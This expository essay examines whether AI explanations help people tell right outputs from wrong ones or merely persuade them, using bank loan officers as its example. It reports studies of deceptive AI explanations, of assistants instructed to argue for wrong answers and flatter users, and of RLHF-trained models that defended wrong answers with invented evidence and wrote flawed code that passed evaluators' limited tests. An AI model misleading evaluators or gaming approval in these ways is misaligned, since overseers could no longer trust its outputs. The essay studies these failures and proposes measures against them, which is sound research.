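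Most people who commented on the reasons found them at least somewhat plausible. Some of the reasons mentioned the singer's delivery, which a system trained on text could not have had information about, and nobody pointed this out. So readers can fail to notice that an explanation is bogus without being persuaded by it. But participants had already committed to an answer and switched very rarely, so the study had little chance of detecting persuasion. No group received real explanations, so the study also can't show how much genuine content would have added.

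A placebo has to be believable. If officers recognise it as nonsense, they may lose confidence in the model, and the real explanation will look better by comparison. The placebo should also match the real explanation in length and tone. Even then, comparing the two doesn't show whether the real content helped people judge or just persuaded them to accept everything, so researchers still need to measure hits and false alarms separately.

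### Explaining wrong answers, and arguing both sides

To measure false alarms, researchers need to include wrong outputs with explanations as fluent as those for right ones. They can then see whether an explanation makes errors harder to reject, as plain justifications did for models judging answers about images. Studies also need right outputs, because if every output were wrong, an explanation that made officers suspicious of everything would score very well.

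The source of the errors also matters. If the bank asks a language model to defend a deliberately wrong recommendation, the explanation may be more polished than one the model would write after making its own mistake. It may also contain contradictions, because the model is arguing against the answer it would otherwise have given. The model's own mistakes are better for estimating what will happen at work, while planted ones can show whether officers notice a particular kind of mistake.

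Another control is to give arguments both for and against an answer. Seeing only reasons to accept it pushes a reader toward accepting, but if she sees reasons on both sides, her decision should depend more on how strong they are. The experiment by Palod and colleagues fits this idea, since people's bias toward accepting the answer was about the same with two-sided arguments as with the answer alone.

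However, seeing arguments against an answer also warns people that it might be wrong. The bank could check for this by giving another group the recommendation with only a plain warning. If that group's sensitivity rises as much, the arguments add nothing beyond the warning. Two-sided arguments also help only when one side's arguments are really better than the other's. A skilled writer can make both sides equally convincing, which leaves a reader who knows nothing about the subject no better able to judge the answer than before.

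People who know the subject may do worse when they see both sides. On problems that participants said they could answer at once, they judged 80.0% of the answers correctly when they saw only the answer and 61.5% when they saw both sides. This comparison probably rests on few judgments, because the researchers had chosen problems that most participants couldn't solve. But an experienced loan officer could plausibly abandon her own correct decision after reading a good argument against it.

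### Making the same prediction sound more convincing

The most direct test of persuasion would keep an explanation's content the same and change only how convincing it sounds. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* comes close to this. In the experiment, 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. GPT-4o wrote three explanations of each model prediction, one in neutral language, one in a persuasive style and one meant to be extremely persuasive. A fourth group saw only the model's prediction.

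Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct. The researchers expected that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the predictions more often and decide less accurately. But accuracy did not fall significantly, and the neutral version most clearly increased how often people followed the predictions. The increase was only marginally significant for the persuasive version and seemed to shrink for the extreme one.

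This suggests that the instruction to persuade added little to the effect of an ordinary explanation. People may have found the extreme version suspicious because its language was exaggerated and manipulative. They also took longer to decide after reading it, and their response times varied widely. Fewer people did better than the AI system in the two persuasive conditions (22.5% and 23.8%) than with the prediction alone (30.0%) or a neutral explanation (31.2%), but these differences were not statistically significant.

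The design isolates persuasive style better than a comparison between different kinds of explanation would. The case and the prediction stayed the same, and the three versions were similar in length and reading difficulty. But GPT-4o wrote each version from scratch, so the content could differ. For example, the persuasive version might mention a student's good attendance while the neutral one mentions how much he studies. A stricter test would start with a fixed list of facts, change only the tone, and have independent readers confirm that every version contains the same facts. Researchers should also check that readers find the persuasive version more convincing, because a model may fail to write persuasively even when asked to.

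### Persuasion without information

In the experiments described so far, the explanations supported whatever the model had predicted. Other experiments have tested explanations designed to mislead. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements on a scale from definitely false to definitely true. After each rating, an AI system labelled the statement true or false, and participants could revise their answer. About half of this feedback was deceptive. Some people saw only the label, and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3.

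Deceptive feedback changed beliefs more when it came with a reason than when it was only a label, and deceptive reasons were more persuasive than honest ones. Neither doing well on a test of careful thinking nor trusting AI less reliably protected people. But people found a reason less credible if the conclusion didn't follow from it. This gives readers some defence, since they can check an argument's logic without knowing the subject, but a logical argument can still start from a false claim.

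The comparison between honest and deceptive explanations needs some caution. Someone who already believes a true statement can't move much further towards "definitely true", so honest explanations may have had less room to change people's ratings. The researchers also kept only explanations that passed their checks, to see what deceptive explanations could do at their best. One of the preprint's examples also seems to be mislabeled. It classes "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation stating that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. One mislabeled item among 28 trivia statements would not explain the overall result, but it does raise questions about the checking.

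*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to ignore an assistant that keeps misleading them. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the table shows how often it changed their mind.

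| Last question | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Persuaded after four right arguments | Persuaded after four wrong arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One they had right and were sure about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One they had right and were sure about | No | 38% | 48% |

People who found out the right answers learned to be more careful with the bad assistant, though it still persuaded most of those who were unsure. Without that feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference. This is a problem for the loan officer, who rarely gets such prompt feedback.

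The experiment with confident participants also included groups that got only a hint, which stated an answer without giving reasons. In the final round, hints changed 17% of people's minds and conversations changed 42%. The assistant always argued for a wrong answer in that round, so the 25-point difference was all persuasion toward a wrong answer.

But the conversations also contained useful information. In the first four rounds, among people who got no feedback and disagreed with the assistant, conversations persuaded 81% when the assistant was right and 48% when it was wrong. Hints persuaded 25% and 32%, respectively. This analysis was exploratory, but the result resembles what happened with reasoning traces. The arguments made people much more willing to accept an answer and also helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

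Whether true arguments had an advantage depended on what people already believed. When Jones and colleagues combined their experiments, they found that language models were only about 1 percentage point more persuasive with true claims than with false ones if participants were 50% confident in their first answer, but about 17 points more persuasive if participants were 90% confident. The larger difference came mostly from people who were confident and right, and therefore harder to mislead. Explanations may work the same way at the bank, where an officer who knows a lot about small businesses, unlike a trainee, has something to compare an explanation with.

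People may have been persuaded partly by things unrelated to the question. Participants were more likely to end up agreeing with the assistant when it flattered them in its first message, even after the researchers controlled for how participants had opened the conversation. This is only a correlation, because the flattery was not randomly assigned. The results show how far persuasion can go without accuracy, but they do not estimate how much ordinary explanations persuade people, because these assistants were instructed to persuade and could reply to objections.

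### Why training on approval can reward convincing mistakes

Nobody has to ask for persuasive explanations to get them. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the developers train the first model to get high predicted scores. If people judge whether each output is correct, the share they approve is

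approval = m × H + (1 − m) × F

Training can raise the approval rate by making more outputs correct, by making correct outputs more convincing, or by making wrong ones more convincing. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and people approve 80% of its right outputs and 50% of its wrong ones. Approval is then 68%. If the model becomes right 70% of the time, approval rises to 71%. If it stays at 60% but people approve 60% of its wrong outputs, approval rises to 72%. Training for approval therefore rewards a convincing mistake as much as an equally convincing correct answer. The worse people are at telling right outputs from wrong ones, the less approval rises when the model becomes more accurate.

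Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found this effect in two small language models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. They approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the outputs after the models' RLHF training, depending on the task and the training signal, but the outputs were hardly any more correct.

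People also became worse at judging whether outputs were correct. In one of the question-answering tests, they accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the model's training and 65.1% afterwards. Their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model learned to write flawed programs that passed the tests people tried, and its code became harder to read.

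These results show that the problem can arise without anyone intending it, but they don't show how common it is. The evaluators had little time, and the passages were several thousand words long. The reward for the programming model was also unusual. Wen and colleagues did not have enough human judgments to train on, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which roughly matched how people checked the programs. Each programming task had 34 tests on average, and a developer who used all of them would have rewarded correct programs much more reliably.

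The models from 2024 were far less capable than current ones, and more recent evidence is indirect. Palod and colleagues suspect that one-sided explanations persuaded their participants because of training on approval, but they didn't compare models with different training. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, while the older GPT-4.5 did so in 40% of comparable ones. But when arguing for a false answer, GPT-5 made misleading statements more often than GPT-4.5 (84% against 66%). These results suggest that a model can become less flattering without becoming more honest. They are only weak evidence about the effects of training, because raters didn't agree well on which statements were misleading and both models had instructions to persuade.

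Developers could instead reward explanations for helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. One possible score is the share of right answers that people accept minus the share of wrong answers that they accept. An explanation style that raises both shares equally would not improve this score. Using it would stop developers from rewarding explanations for making wrong answers convincing, but it requires questions with known answers, and a model could still learn to exploit evaluators' habits on those questions.

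### Persuasion that depends on being right

An explanation sometimes needs to persuade. If the model correctly recommends a loan for Judith and the officer still refuses after reading the explanation, the explanation has failed in an important way. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) treats persuasibility as a property to evaluate in its own right, for example by comparing explanations with the features that human annotators consider important. It also cautions that the comparison works badly on complicated tasks, where different groups of users may disagree about what matters.

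This position is reasonable as long as researchers also look at the wrong outputs. A good explanation should persuade people more when the model is right than when it is wrong, which means raising sensitivity in the measures used here. Researchers can't test for that by measuring agreement with human annotators, since an explanation of a wrong output may cite exactly the features people expect.

Sometimes even a general increase in acceptance is an improvement. Signal detection theory gives the acceptance bias that leads to the best decisions for someone with a given sensitivity:

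best acceptance bias = ln[(m × cost of rejecting a right output) / ((1 − m) × cost of accepting a wrong one)] / sensitivity

In the first example, officers without explanations have a sensitivity of 0.78. If the model is right 80% of the time and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, their best acceptance bias is 1.78. They should then accept about 98% of right outputs and 92% of wrong ones, because they are too poor at spotting errors to gain much by overruling the model. Their actual bias is only 0.14, so a purely persuasive explanation would help them. But if accepting a wrong output is four times as bad as rejecting a right one, the best bias is 0, and they already accept slightly too much.

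A persuasive explanation can therefore be useful to people who reject too many good recommendations, but it's risky, because it will go on persuading them even if the model gets worse or the cost of a mistake rises. The bank could instead tell its officers how often the model is right, and update the figure when it changes.
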